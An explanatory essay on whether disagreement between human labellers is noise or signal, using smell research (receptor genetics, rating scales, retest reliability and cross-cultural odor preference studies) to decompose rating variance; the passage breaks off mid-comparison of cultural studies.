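# Learning concepts from human labels that disagree by culture and individual: evidence from the sense of smell

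## When is disagreement between labels information, and why study it through smell?

An odorant is a molecule, or a mixture of molecules, that people can smell. People often describe the same odorant differently, and occasionally in opposite ways. Sagar, Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *High-precision mapping reveals the structure of odor coding in the human brain*, scanned three people for 18 hours each while they smelled and rated 160 odorants. The first subject rated one of these, a small alcohol called 2-methyl-1-butanol, as sweaty and decayed, while the second found it pleasant and floral. Fadelli (2023), in *Study sheds light on the neural underpinning of subjective odor perceptions*, reprinted this example from the paper.

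Suppose someone wants to train a model to predict how a molecule smells from its chemical structure. The training data must include a label for 2-methyl-1-butanol, but the two subjects gave different ones. One of them may have made a mistake, had a cold that day, or used "floral" loosely. Or the alcohol may really smell different to them, in which case both labels are right, and a label halfway between them would describe a smell that neither person perceived. The same problem arises whenever raters disagree. A rater is anyone who supplies a label, whether by sniffing vials, annotating text or comparing two answers from an AI system.

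### One true label plus error

Supervised machine learning fits a model to pairs of inputs and labels. Training compares the model's prediction for each input with the label, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. In its simplest form, supervised learning uses one label per input, so when several raters label the same item, developers commonly merge their answers into an aggregated label by majority vote, averaging or a statistical model of the raters.

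This makes sense if every item has one true label and the raters miss it at random. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the assumption as a sum:

label = true value of the item + error

If raters' errors are independent and average zero, the mean of 25 ratings has a typical error one fifth the size of a single rater's, and adding raters reduces it further. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces the assumption that each item has one correct label to the field's standard textbooks. The assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, since the writer meant either a 7 or a 1.

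Survey researchers treat the true value as a property of the person. When they ask people how many hours of television they watch, the true answer might be three for one person and none for another, and some people will misremember. Chew and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers instead treat the true value as a property of the item and count differences between people as error. A smell rating fits neither scheme, because it depends on both the molecule and the person smelling it.

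Some text labels don't fit either. In the VariErr dataset, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explained their choices. Two months later they judged the pooled answers again without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. But when Chew and colleagues counted only answers that the same annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Both figures may be exaggerated, because the ambiguous items were identified from patterns in the same annotations. Annotators mostly stood by their answers, including ones that a majority vote would discard. In the same dataset, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators differ in how often they use each label and in whom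 they agree with.

Still, annotators can be consistently wrong. Two annotators may agree year after year because they use the same bad shortcut, such as counting the words two sentences share. Chew and colleagues raise this objection to their own result, and the annotations are not enough to determine whether it is correct.

### What goes into a smell rating

Smelling begins when odor molecules bind to receptors, which are proteins on nerve cells in the upper part of the nose. Humans have about 400 working types of receptor, according to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023). One kind of odor molecule activates several types, and one type responds to several kinds of molecule, so the brain receives a pattern across many receptors rather than a dedicated "garlic" signal. Context also affects what people perceive. Dikeçligil and Gottfried give the example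 of a substance in a paper bag that people take for fine cheese until someone relabels the bag as vomit.

Researchers who want to know what a person smelled mostly have to ask. Keller and Vosshall (2016), in *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*, analyzed the answers of 55 people who had smelled 480 molecules at two concentrations over ten visits. The raters used sliders that ran from 0 to 100 to rate each smell's intensity, its pleasantness, and how well each of 20 descriptors (words such as "garlic" or "sweet") applied to it. A 0 means "extremely weak" for intensity, "extremely unpleasant" for pleasantness and "not at all" for a descriptor, according to *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features*.

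The design of the sliders also affects the ratings. The pleasantness slider started at 50 and raters had to move it. The descriptor sliders started at 0 and raters could leave them there, so a 0 for "fish" may mean that the rater smelled no fish or that the rater didn't bother to answer. Across 1,000 stimuli, one person applied descriptors 508 times and another 9,678 times. Smelling ability probably doesn't explain the difference. When Keller and Vosshall also invited people to describe smells in their own words, one person did so for 2 stimuli and another for 803, and both had above-average scores for smelling ability. A rater's response style is the way they habitually use a scale, whatever the item.

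A rating therefore mixes several things. For molecule m, person p from cultural group g, and occasion t, it is the sum

rating(m, p, t) = overall mean + molecule(m) + style(p) + culture(g, m) + personal(p, m) + noise(m, p, t)

| Term | Example on the pleasantness scale | Who would want to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule effect | Vanillin scores well above the average molecule | A chemist relating structure to smell; a company selling one soap to everybody |
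| Response style | One person's ratings run ten points high, whatever is in the vial | Someone calibrating a panel of raters |
| Culture-by-molecule effect | People in one country like a molecule more than people elsewhere do | A company choosing a scent for that country |
| Person-by-molecule effect | One person dislikes a molecule that compatriots enjoy | Someone choosing a perfume for that person; a geneticist looking for the cause |
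| Occasion noise | The same person rates the same vial lower on Tuesday | Hardly anyone, except perhaps a doctor following a patient's recovery from a cold |

Apart from the culture term, the sum comes from generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with exams, where some pupils are better than others, some questions are harder than others, and John happens to be especially good on item 1. Each term after the mean is a deviation that averages to zero. If the terms are also independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so we can ask what share of the disagreement each term accounts for.

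Whether a term is information depends on what you want to predict. The person-by-molecule effect is a nuisance for a model of the average panelist, just like the effect of a panelist's cold, and averaging over enough people removes it. But it is most of what there is to learn for a model of one particular person, because the molecule effect is common to everyone and response style only shifts all of that person's ratings up or down together.

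The response-style term may reflect real differences in perception as well as habits of using the scale. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, split ratings of voices and faces in much the same way. Someone who rates every voice as attractive may find every voice attractive, or may just favor the high end of the scale. They therefore counted only the rater-by-voice part as personal taste. Even by this strict measure, taste mattered about as much as shared opinion for traits like trustworthiness, though less for a speaker's gender, age or health. Intensity ratings of smells raise the same difficulty, since a person with a keen nose and a person who favors high numbers will both rate everything as strong.

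Simple addition also misses a common difference in how people use the scale. Some use all of it while others stay between 40 and 60, which stretches or shrinks the differences between their ratings of molecules. Because the sum has no term for this stretching, it ends up in the person-by-molecule effect, where it looks like personal perception.

### What a second sniff adds

Two invented people, Ada and Ben, each smell molecules X and Y and rate how pleasant each one is. The table gives their first ratings and two possible sets of ratings from a second sniff.

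| | First sniff | Second sniff, case A | Second sniff, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, molecule X | 80 | 76 | 52 |
| Ada, molecule Y | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Ben, molecule X | 40 | 44 | 68 |
| Ben, molecule Y | 50 | 46 | 22 |

For the first sniff alone, the mean of the four ratings is 50. Molecule X averages 60 and Y averages 40, so the molecule effects are +10 and −10. Ada averages 55 and Ben 45, so their response styles are +5 and −5. Ada's expected rating for X is therefore 50 + 10 + 5 = 65. She gave it 80, which leaves a difference of +15. The same arithmetic leaves −15 for Ada on Y, −15 for Ben on X and +15 for Ben on Y.

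One sniff of each molecule isn't enough to tell whether Ada's apparent preference for X and Ben's for Y are real. The 15 points are the sum of a personal effect and noise, so one sniff gives one equation with two unknowns. The split could be 15 and 0, 0 and 15, or 40 and −25. Recruiting more people or buying more molecules doesn't help, because each new combination of person and molecule has its own personal effect and noise. Verhelst makes the same point about exams that each pupil sits once, where the analyst can estimate only the sum of the two variances.

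The two cases have the same first sniff but different second sniffs. In case A, the second sniff's leftovers are +11, −11, −11 and +11, the same pattern as before. Averaged over the two sniffs, the personal effect is 13 points in size, while each person's two ratings of a molecule differ by only 4. In case B, the leftovers are −13, +13, +13 and −13, which reverses the pattern. The average shrinks to 1 point, and the two ratings differ by 28. The disagreement in the first sniff was therefore mostly a lasting difference between Ada and Ben in case A, and nearly all noise in case B.

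The general method is to multiply each leftover from the first sniff by the matching leftover from the second. The personal effect is present both times, but the noise in one sniff is independent of the noise in the other. Over many people and molecules, the noise therefore averages out of these products, and their average estimates the variance of the personal effect alone. The average of the *squared* leftovers from a single sniff estimates that variance plus the variance of the noise. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the variance of the noise. Four ratings are far too few for this to work in practice. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between a rater's first and second labels for the same items, uses the same idea.

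All of this assumes that the noise is fresh on each repeat. Verhelst describes a pupil whose school is always noisy. The noise lowers the pupil's score every time, so retesting at that school can't reveal it as error. If Ada has a cold and sniffs twice in one afternoon, the cold counts as part of her personal perception, so what counts as "personal" depends on the time between sniffs. Repeats also can't separate the personal effect from the cultural one. If Ada and Ben grew up in different countries, the 13 points could belong to either effect, and only testing more people from each country would help.

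Real repeat ratings look more like case A than case B, though they are quite noisy. In *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors*, Bierling, Croy and colleagues (2025) had 60 people rate six odorants twice, about a week apart. Pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.81 between the two occasions and intensity ratings at 0.63. The molecule effect raises both figures because they pool all six odorants, and an odorant that most people like one week is one that most people like the next. Within a single odorant, the molecule effect is the same for everybody and so doesn't raise the correlation. The pleasantness correlations for single odorants run from 0.51 to 0.74, which means that roughly half to three quarters of the variance between people in how pleasant they found a given odorant remained a week later. Response style accounts for some of that, and with only six odorants,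 people may have remembered some of their answers.

Sagar and colleagues studied far fewer people but used many more odorants. For two of their subjects, repeated ratings correlated at 0.59 and 0.66, while the correlation between the two subjects was only 0.38. If they had differed only because of noise, they would have agreed with each other about as well as with themselves. Using particular words differently could explain part of the gap, but the brain scans suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Models that predicted a subject's brain responses to odorants did better with that subject's own ratings than with another subject's. These results from three people show that lasting personal differences exist, but give little idea of how large they usually are.

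The 2-methyl-1-butanol example meets these standards fairly well. Subjects rated one descriptor per trial, so "sweaty" and "decayed" came from separate sniffs, and a single slip can't explain the contrast. Elsewhere, though, Keller and Vosshall gave their panel a high concentration of the molecule twice, and the average intensity and descriptors changed substantially between the two presentations. They say they do not understand why. Separate slips by 55 people should mostly cancel in an average, so a cause common to the whole panel, perhaps a difference between the vials, seems more likely.

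### Why smell is a useful test case

Stable disagreement among text annotators leaves open whether they see things differently or share bad habits. With smell, researchers can sometimes find out without asking the raters anything, because some causes of disagreement, such as inherited differences in receptors, are known and measurable. Few other kinds of label allow this kind of check. When a disagreement about an odorant lines up with a genetic difference, carelessness is no longer a good explanation for it.

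An experimenter can also give everyone the same molecule at the same dilution, and can describe it by its structure, which doesn't depend on how anyone thinks it smells. Even so, the samples and testing conditions may differ. Keller and Vosshall's chemicals were more than 97 percent pure, but they warn that the impurities can affect the smell, especially when the molecule itself is odorless. Bierling and colleagues gave one odorant, 4-decanolide, to all nine of their groups, and its mean intensity was 59 in one group and 76 in another. Part of that gap may come from the setting, since the first group smelled it at home and the second in a laboratory, where people rated odorants as slightly stronger.

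Finally, the individual ratings are public, while many datasets offer only averages. Keller and Vosshall released every rating from their 55 people, and Bierling and colleagues released those of 1,227 people on 74 odorants. Neither dataset is ideal for separating the terms of the sum. Keller and Vosshall repeated only 20 of their 480 molecules. In the larger dataset, most people rated ten odorants once each, and the repeats come from the group of 60. Sagar and colleagues, who also share their ratings, have many repeats but only three people. None of the three datasets is much use for estimating the culture-by-molecule effect. Keller and Vosshall recruited everyone around New York, and nearly all of Bierling and colleagues' participants grew up in Germany. The public file doesn't show which participants grew up elsewhere, because the researchers removed nationality and mother tongue to protect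 anonymity.

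## Why do two people smell the same molecule differently?

Two people smell the same molecule differently partly because their smell receptors differ. Humans have about 400 working types of these receptors, and the genes for them vary from person to person. Everyone has two copies of each gene, and *From musk to body odor* (2022) estimates that about 30 percent of these copies work differently in any two people. What people have smelled before and what they think they are smelling also matter.

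### From gene to percept

Some mutations cut a receptor protein short, so that it doesn't work at all. About 43 percent of copies of the gene OR2B11, whose receptor responds to cinnamaldehyde, have such a mutation. More often, a mutation replaces one amino acid with another. The receptor may then become more or less sensitive, or respond as before, and which of these happens is hard to predict from the gene sequence. Researchers therefore test the receptor in cultured cells. They insert its gene together with the gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, so that an active receptor switches the luciferase on. Then they add the odorant and measure the light.

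American researchers used this method to compare variants of 27 receptors, and found variants that changed the response in 17 of them. The variants changed how strongly a receptor responded, but apparently not which odorants it responded to. The researchers tested only 55 very different odorants, so they could have missed subtle shifts. They then looked up the variants in the genomes of 1,092 people from several continents. Each person has two copies of each gene, or 54 in total. On average, two people differed at 16 of these copies if the researchers counted every untested variant as normal, and at 22 if they counted every untested variant as different.

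So the same molecule sends somewhat different signals to two people's brains. This doesn't necessarily change what they smell, because other receptors that respond to the molecule might compensate for a weak one. A researcher quoted in Monell Chemical Senses Center's *Do You Smell What I Smell?* said many scientists expected this. To test it, researchers needed genetic data and smell ratings from the same people.

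### Androstenone and specific anosmia

Androstenone is a steroid that derives from testosterone. Some people call it sweaty or urinous, others call it sweet or floral, and some smell nothing. Matsunami, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Compositions and Methods for Characterizing and Regulating Olfactory Sensation*, a patent application, write that up to 30 percent of people have reduced sensitivity to it. About 6 percent have a specific anosmia, which means that they can't smell this one compound although their sense of smell is otherwise normal. Inheritance plays a part. Identical twins resemble each other in their androstenone thresholds more than fraternal twins do, according to *Genetic Elucidation of Human Hyperosmia to Isovaleric Acid*. (A threshold is the lowest concentration that a person can detect.)

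Matsunami and colleagues found that the receptor OR7D4 responds to androstenone and the closely related steroid androstadienone, but to none of 64 other odorants. This selectivity makes the genetics much easier to study. A common variant, WM, differs from the usual version, RT, by two amino acids and barely responds to either steroid.

The team then studied 391 adults from the New York area who had rated 66 odorants on two visits and given blood. Of these, 242 had two RT copies, 96 had one RT and one WM, and 10 had two WM. Nobody knew the genotypes during the ratings. As a group, people with at least one WM copy found both steroids weaker and less unpleasant than people with two RT copies did. None of the ten people with two WM copies called either steroid "extremely unpleasant".

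This correlation is unlikely to come from some other gene that people inherit along with OR7D4. Neighboring receptors hardly responded to the steroids in cells, and people with a rare OR7D4 variant that responds *more* strongly in cells tend to be more sensitive to the steroids.

In *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, Keller, Hempstead and colleagues (2012) attribute almost 40 percent of the variability in how strong people found concentrated androstenone to OR7D4. That seems too high. The original analysis of the same participants gave 30 percent for androstenone, and reached 39 percent only when the researchers averaged each person's ratings of both steroids at both concentrations. Averaging removes noise, so the same genetic effect accounts for a larger share of the remaining variability. The regression also included gender, race and response style, and the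 figures may include some of the variability those explain. The shares for pleasantness were smaller, at 10 percent for androstenone and 19 percent for the combined average.

### How far one receptor usually goes

Androstenone is an extreme case, because so few receptors seem to detect it. Guaiacol, which smells of wood smoke, is a more ordinary example. It activates a receptor called OR10G4, and researchers had the OR10G4 sequences of 308 of the same New Yorkers. Variants of the receptor explained about 15 percent of the variance in how intense people found guaiacol and 10 percent in how pleasant they found it. People with less sensitive variants tended to find it weaker and more pleasant. Vanillin also activates OR10G4, though only weakly, and the variants explained no measurable variance in how people rated it, so a difference seen in cells does not always appear in people's ratings.

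In *Genetic variation across the human olfactory receptor repertoire alters odor perception*, Trimmer, Keller and colleagues (2019) sequenced the receptor genes of 332 people and compared them with 276 measures of smell: the intensity and pleasantness of 68 stimuli at two concentrations, three detection thresholds and a score for general smelling ability. Variation in a single receptor was often associated with a change in perception. Tests in cells supported the link in ten cases, and in eight of those, people with the weaker version of the receptor perceived the smell as less intense. For example, variation in the receptor OR11A1 had a correlation of 0.36 with the perceived intensity of 2-ethylfenchol, accounting for about 13 percent of the variance.

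| Odorant | What the researchers knew about each person | Intensity variance explained | Pleasantness variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Androstenone | OR7D4 variants | 30% | 10% |
| Androstadienone | OR7D4 variants | 31% | 16% |
| Guaiacol | OR10G4 variants | 15% | 10% |
| Vanillin | OR10G4 variants | None detected | None detected |

Even when Trimmer and colleagues combined a receptor's genotype with ancestry, age and gender, they could explain 10 to 20 percent of the variation in only 15 of the 276 measures. Their stimuli and tests match those of the earlier New York work, so some of the same people probably took part in both. If so, much of what is known about receptor genes and perception comes from a few hundred New Yorkers.

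Other groups have found that weak versions of three more receptors raise people's thresholds for isovaleric acid (sweaty socks), cis-3-hexen-1-ol (cut grass) and beta-ionone, as Dikeçligil and Gottfried report. *From musk to body odor* counted 15 associations with support from cell tests and 13 more with strong genetic evidence alone. These are few compared with the roughly 400 receptors and the far larger number of odorants.

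The sequence of a receptor gene also doesn't show how many nerve cells use it. Mice with more nerve cells of one type are more sensitive to the odorants those cells detect, according to *Variation in olfactory neuron repertoires is genetically controlled and environmentally modulated*. A study of 26 people found that the activity of receptor genes in the nose varied from person to person, but it is still unclear whether humans vary as much as mice do.

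### Experience

Even for androstenone, genes don't fully explain why people smell it differently. Some people who at first can't smell it gain the ability after repeated exposure, and Keller and colleagues call previous exposure the most important environmental influence on how people perceive it. A stable difference in how two people smell a molecule can therefore be acquired.

Likes and dislikes are harder to trace to a cause. In New York, people who used perfume gave higher pleasantness ratings to four perfume odorants, including two aldehydes that are key ingredients of perfumes such as Chanel No. 5. A one-time survey can't show whether wearing perfume teaches people to like these smells or whether people who like them buy more perfume.

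Studies from different decades have also found that men and women disagree about different smells. In 1924, women liked menthol and citronella more than men did, and men preferred cedarwood oil. A large survey in the 1980s found that women liked eugenol, the smell of cloves, more than men did. Keller and colleagues found none of these differences but found seven others, the largest for guaiacol, which men liked more. They suggest that what men and women associate with these smells has changed over the century. Some of the older differences may also have been flukes, which would explain their disappearance just as well.

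### Names

A person's opinion of a smell can also change within minutes. In 2001, Rachel Herz and Julia von Clef had people smell the same odorants under pleasant and unpleasant names. They called a mixture of isovaleric and butyric acid either "parmesan cheese" or "vomit", for example. The names changed the pleasantness ratings so much that Herz and von Clef described the effect as an olfactory illusion. In other experiments, researchers called citral either "squeezed lemons" or "insect repellant", and the name affected people's physiological reactions as well as their ratings.

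Cormiea and Fischer (2023), in *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels*, point out that when a name changes how people describe a smell, they might be smelling the same thing and judging it differently. They reasoned that if a name makes two smells more distinct, it should also make them easier to tell apart. They tested this with brown sugar and black pepper, because people in earlier experiments had rated these two smells as much less similar once they knew what each one was.

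Cormiea and Fischer prepared nine bottles, from pure brown sugar through seven mixtures to pure black pepper. On each of 108 trials, participants sniffed a bottle and said whether it was more like reference bottle A or B. Half of them knew what A and B contained. For each person, the researchers plotted how often the answer was B against the proportion of pepper. The curve is steep for someone who discriminates well, because they switch from A to B over a narrow range of mixtures. Among the 92 people in the analysis, the two groups' curves did not differ significantly in steepness (p = 0.94).

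The two findings are compatible, because Cormiea and Fischer didn't measure pleasantness and Herz and von Clef didn't test whether people could tell smells apart. The newer experiment makes it less likely that names sharpen the sense of smell, but it used only one pair of smells. Names might also change how both smells seem without making them easier to tell apart, just as two shades of gray can both look darker in dim light but remain as easy to tell apart.

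People are poor at naming smells without help, so two raters who sniff the same unmarked vial may guess different sources. If one thinks of cheese and the other of vomit, they could disagree sharply about how pleasant the smell is, even with identical receptors. If each made the same guess a week later, the disagreement would appear again on a retest. A stable personal difference could therefore arise without a genetic cause, though how often this happens is unknown.

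### Is there a personal pattern?

In 2015, Secundo and colleagues studied each person's whole pattern of perception rather than looking for causes one odorant at a time. They asked 89 people to rate 28 odorants on a long list of descriptors, then used each person's ratings to calculate how similar every pair of odorants was for that person. They called the resulting set of similarities an olfactory fingerprint, and found that every participant had a distinct one. A habit of rating everything high has little effect on the fingerprint, because the method compares a person's ratings only with that person's other ratings.

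Differences between fingerprints could be partly noise because, as Secundo and colleagues acknowledged, perception fluctuates over time. They therefore compared the fingerprints of 130 people with their HLA types, the immune-system genes that doctors match for transplants. People with similar fingerprints were more likely to have similar HLA types. Pure noise couldn't produce that result, so the fingerprints must contain something lasting. HLA genes don't detect odorants, but they lie close to a group of receptor genes, and people may inherit the two together. Shared ancestry could also contribute, since relatives and people from the same country tend to have similar immune and receptor genes and eat similar food.

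The New York data offer more direct evidence of stability. Keller and colleagues brought 56 participants back more than a year later to rate 15 stimuli again. Their ratings had changed no more over the year than over 30 minutes. Most of the inconsistency therefore arises between one sniff and the next, probably because of shifts in attention and similar causes, and very little comes from colds, hormones or slowly changing taste.

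### How much has a known cause?

In the same study, Keller and colleagues measured how closely participants agreed by correlating the ratings of every possible pair, comparing only the order in which each person ranked the stimuli. The median correlation was 0.68 for pleasantness and 0.36 for intensity. When they compared each person's intensity ratings from the first visit with that person's ratings a week later, the median was 0.66. Two people therefore typically agreed about pleasantness about as well as one person's intensity ratings agreed between visits.

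These correlations suggest that the molecule, the person and noise each account for roughly a third of the variation in intensity ratings. Two people's ratings share only the effect of the molecule, so the correlation of 0.36 between people puts the molecule's share at about 36 percent. One person's ratings on two visits also share a personal effect, which here includes any effect of culture. That raises the correlation to 0.66, so the personal share is about 30 percent, and noise makes up the remaining 34 percent. If the comparison between people used each person's average over two visits, as most of the study did, the personal share rises to about 36 percent and the molecule's share falls to about 30 percent.

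The split depends heavily on the choice of stimuli. Before the study, the researchers had diluted most of the odorants to one of two standard strengths. This removed much of the real difference in intensity between molecules, so there was less for people to agree on. The researchers didn't restrict pleasantness in this way, and the stimuli ranged from vanillin to isovaleric acid. The gap between 0.68 and 0.36 therefore partly results from the design, and doesn't show that intensity is generally more personal than pleasantness.

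Only a small part of the personal share has an identified cause. Receptor variants explain up to about a third of the differences in perceived intensity for two steroids, and around 15 percent for a few other odorants. For most odorants, nobody has found a receptor variant that matters. Noise lowers these figures, because no gene can explain it. But even if half of the variance between people were noise, genotype, ancestry, age and gender would account for only 20 to 40 percent of the stable half in the 15 measures that Trimmer and colleagues explained best.

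Demographic groups differ in over 100 ways in the New York data, but a group difference is often only a clue to its cause. Younger people, women and non-smokers had a keener sense of smell on average. This affects their ratings of nearly every smell, so it has little to do with disagreement about particular molecules. The largest group difference in intensity ratings was for nonyl aldehyde, which Asian participants found stronger than Caucasian participants did. Keller and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

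African-American participants found androstadienone stronger than Caucasian participants did, partly because the working version of the OR7D4 gene, called RT, is more common among African-Americans. Among participants with either two RT copies or one RT copy and one copy of the impaired version, WM, 9 of 64 African-Americans carried WM, compared with 62 of 169 Caucasians. A researcher who had only the ratings might easily have thought the difference was cultural.

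## How much disagreement about smells is cultural?

Culture seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement about smells. When people from different cultures say which smells they prefer, preferences specific to their group account for roughly 4 to 8 percent of the variance. Differences between people within a group, including noise, account for far more. Cultures differ more visibly in the overall level of their ratings, such as how strong they say smells are in general, but that may come from habits in using rating scales.

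### Nine cultures rank ten odorants

Most cross-cultural research on smell has compared city dwellers, who buy perfumes and flavored products from the same global industry. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) tested 225 people in nine communities, including groups with less exposure to these products. Seven of the communities were small-scale societies, such as the Maniq, who hunt and gather in the rainforest of southern Thailand, and the Seri of Mexico's desert coast. The other two were urban groups in Mexico and Thailand.

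Participants smelled ten pens, each containing a different odorant, and lined them up from most to least pleasant. The odorants included vanillin, eugenol (cloves) and isovaleric acid (sweaty socks). The researchers chose ranking because rating scales are unusual in some of these communities and not everyone there uses numbers.

Arshamian and colleagues then divided the variance in the ranks into three parts. The odorant itself explained 41 percent, because some odorants ranked high or low nearly everywhere. Culture explained 6 percent, because some groups ranked particular odorants higher or lower than people in general did (the culture-by-molecule effect). The remaining 54 percent came from differences between individuals within a group. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) For comparison, they cite an estimate that culture may drive up to half of the variance in judgments of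 facial attractiveness.

Two controls help to interpret the 6 percent. In the first, the researchers shuffled the odorant labels differently for each culture but identically for everyone within it, to simulate cultures with unrelated preferences. Culture then explained 41 percent, so the method can detect a large cultural effect. In the second, they shuffled people between cultures. The resulting arbitrary groups still explained 2 percent, because group averages differ a little by chance. Averaging over 25 people leaves 1/25 of the variance between individuals, and 1/25 of the 59 percent that the odorant doesn't explain is about 2 percent. Subtracting this from the 6 percent leaves a cultural effect of about 4 percent.

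The 54 percent includes noise as well as personal taste. Ranking itself may add some of that noise, since someone who is indifferent between four of the pens still has to put them in some order. The retest by Bierling and colleagues in Germany gives a rough idea of the split, since half to three quarters of the variance between people in how pleasant they found a given odorant remained a week later. If the same held in the nine communities, 27 to 40 of the 54 points would be lasting differences between people. The true figure may be lower, because the German one includes response style, which ranking removes, and because conditions in the field are harder to control. Even 27 points would be several times the effect of culture.

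In a much larger survey in 1986, more than a million *National Geographic* readers from about 80 countries rated six smells. Here too, what people found pleasant varied much more between individuals than between countries.

### Why groups agree when individuals don't

The average rankings of the different cultures were very similar, with a mean correlation of 0.82. Individuals agreed much less. Arshamian and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of odorant pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.28 for two people from different cultures and 0.32 for two people from the same culture. Of the 45 pairs that ten odorants make, people from different cultures therefore agreed on about 29 and people from the same culture on about 30.

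These results are compatible because averaging removes most individual variation. Suppose each person's response to an odorant is the sum of a part everyone shares and an individual part, which may be personal preference or noise. If the total variance is 1 and the shared part has variance ρ, the individual part has variance 1 − ρ. Two people's responses then correlate at ρ, because they have only the shared part in common.

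Now average the responses of n people in each of two groups. The shared part is the same for everyone and keeps its variance of ρ. The individual parts are independent of one another, so averaging reduces their variance to (1 − ρ)/n. Each group average therefore has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, and the covariance between the two averages is ρ. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation between group averages = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

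Since the odorant explained 41 percent of the variance, ρ is about 0.4. (Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation, and a tau of 0.28 corresponds to roughly 0.4.) The formula gives 10/10.6, or 0.94, for groups of 25, and 0.77 for groups of five.

Individuals' ratings of pictures also agree much less than group averages do. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, individuals' ratings of how beautiful images were had an average correlation of 0.40. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves and compared the halves' average ratings, the correlation was 0.976.

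A correlation of 0.82 between cultures is therefore weak evidence about whether individuals agree. It is also lower than the 0.94 we would expect if all the cultures had identical tastes, so tastes may differ somewhat between cultures. Part of the shortfall comes from the Maniq, who agreed least with other groups and had no consensus among themselves. A test with pictures showed that they understood the task, but the researchers suspected that humidity had affected some of the odorants there.

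How much culture matters also depends on whether someone wants to predict one person's ranks or a group's average. A company choosing one scent for a whole country has more reason to think about culture than someone choosing a perfume for a friend. Culture explains 6 percent of the variance in individuals' ranks. Averaging across a group removes most of the individual variance, leaving 41 points for the odorant and 6 for culture, so culture's share rises to 13 percent, or about 9 percent after the correction for luck.

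### Levels and habits in sixteen regions

In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025) collected ratings instead of rankings from 909 people in 16 countries, nearly always in one city per country. Participants smelled eight odorants and rated each on 12 scales from 0 to 100, including pleasant, intense, edible and bitter.

For each scale, the researchers calculated how far a person's rating of each odorant was from the average of all participants, then averaged these deviations over the eight odorants. This gave each person a "fingerprint" of 12 numbers, one for each scale. Region explained 9.6 percent of the variance in fingerprints, age 1.1 percent and gender 0.3 percent. With 16 groups and about 900 people, region would explain between 1 and 2 percent by chance alone.

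The 9.6 percent and the 6 percent from the ranking study measure different things, because the fingerprint behind the 9.6 percent averages over odorants. Suppose people in one city rate a banana smell 20 points more pleasant than average and a sweaty smell 20 points less pleasant. Arshamian and colleagues were looking for local preferences like these, but the two deviations cancel in the fingerprint. If people instead rate every smell ten points too high, their fingerprint is +10. In terms of the sum in the first section, averaging keeps response style and removes most of the culture-by-molecule effect. The 9.6 percent therefore shows that regions differ in the general level of their ratings, but it can't show whether that difference comes from perception or from how people use the scale.

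Region explained 17 percent of the variance in the intensity component but only 8 percent in the pleasantness component, so Drnovsek and colleagues suggest that intensity may distinguish populations better than pleasantness does. People in some regions may perceive smells as stronger, because of their receptors or the local air, or they may just tend to give higher ratings. But if they rated everything higher, region should matter about equally for all 12 scales, and it explained only 3 percent of the variance for "bitter" and "natural", so the tendency would have to be limited to certain scales. Translation could produce such a pattern, since a word like "aromatic", for which region explained 15 percent, may not mean quite the same thing in every language.

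Drnovsek and colleagues also calculated fingerprints of the kind Secundo and colleagues had introduced, using the distances between all 28 pairs of odorants. Region explained 8.2 percent of the variance in these fingerprints. A habit of rating everything high doesn't affect the distances, but spreading ratings twice as widely doubles them.

Groups differ in how widely they spread their ratings. In *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues (2010) mainly tested whether chemical sensors could predict how pleasant people find a smell, but they also compared native Israelis with people who had moved to Israel from rural Ethiopia about two years earlier. The Ethiopians tended to use the ends of the scale, and the researchers had trouble explaining to them how a rating scale works. The two groups' ratings of 22 essential oils correlated at 0.75 but differed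 significantly for seven oils. Some of those differences might reflect how the groups used the scale, because avoiding the middle raises the ratings of pleasant oils and lowers those of unpleasant ones.

The distance between two ratings also doesn't show which smell a person preferred. Someone who rates banana 80 for pleasantness and sweat 20 has the same distance between them as someone who does the reverse. So the 8.2 percent could include differences in how people use the rating scale and miss some real differences in preference. Drnovsek and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with both fingerprints. People in some regions, such as Germany and Poland, agreed with one another more than people in others, such as the Philippines, and this may explain part of the regional effect.

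### What rankings leave out

Two later studies of small-scale societies, both based on pleasantness ratings, attribute a larger role to culture. Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, tested 582 people: Hadza hunter-gatherers from Tanzania, Tsimane' from the Bolivian Amazon, Yali from the highlands of New Guinea, Poles and Malaysians. Participants rated 15 smells, including coffee, onion, leather and rose. Differences between smells explained 14 percent of the variance in ratings, and differences between populations explained 7 percent. A model that also allowed preferences among the smells to differ by population explained 28 percent.

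Sorokowski and colleagues compare their 7 percent with the 6 percent in the ranking study, but the 7 percent is a difference in the overall level of the ratings. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the Hadza's ratings averaged 29 across all 15 smells and the Poles' averaged 55. A ranking can't show such a difference, because everyone who ranks ten pens uses the ranks 1 to 10, which always average 5.5.

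The 6 percent is best compared with the share that population-specific preferences add, which is 28 − 14 − 7 = 7 percent. The last column of the table shows the shares recalculated after removing the differences in level, as ranking does.

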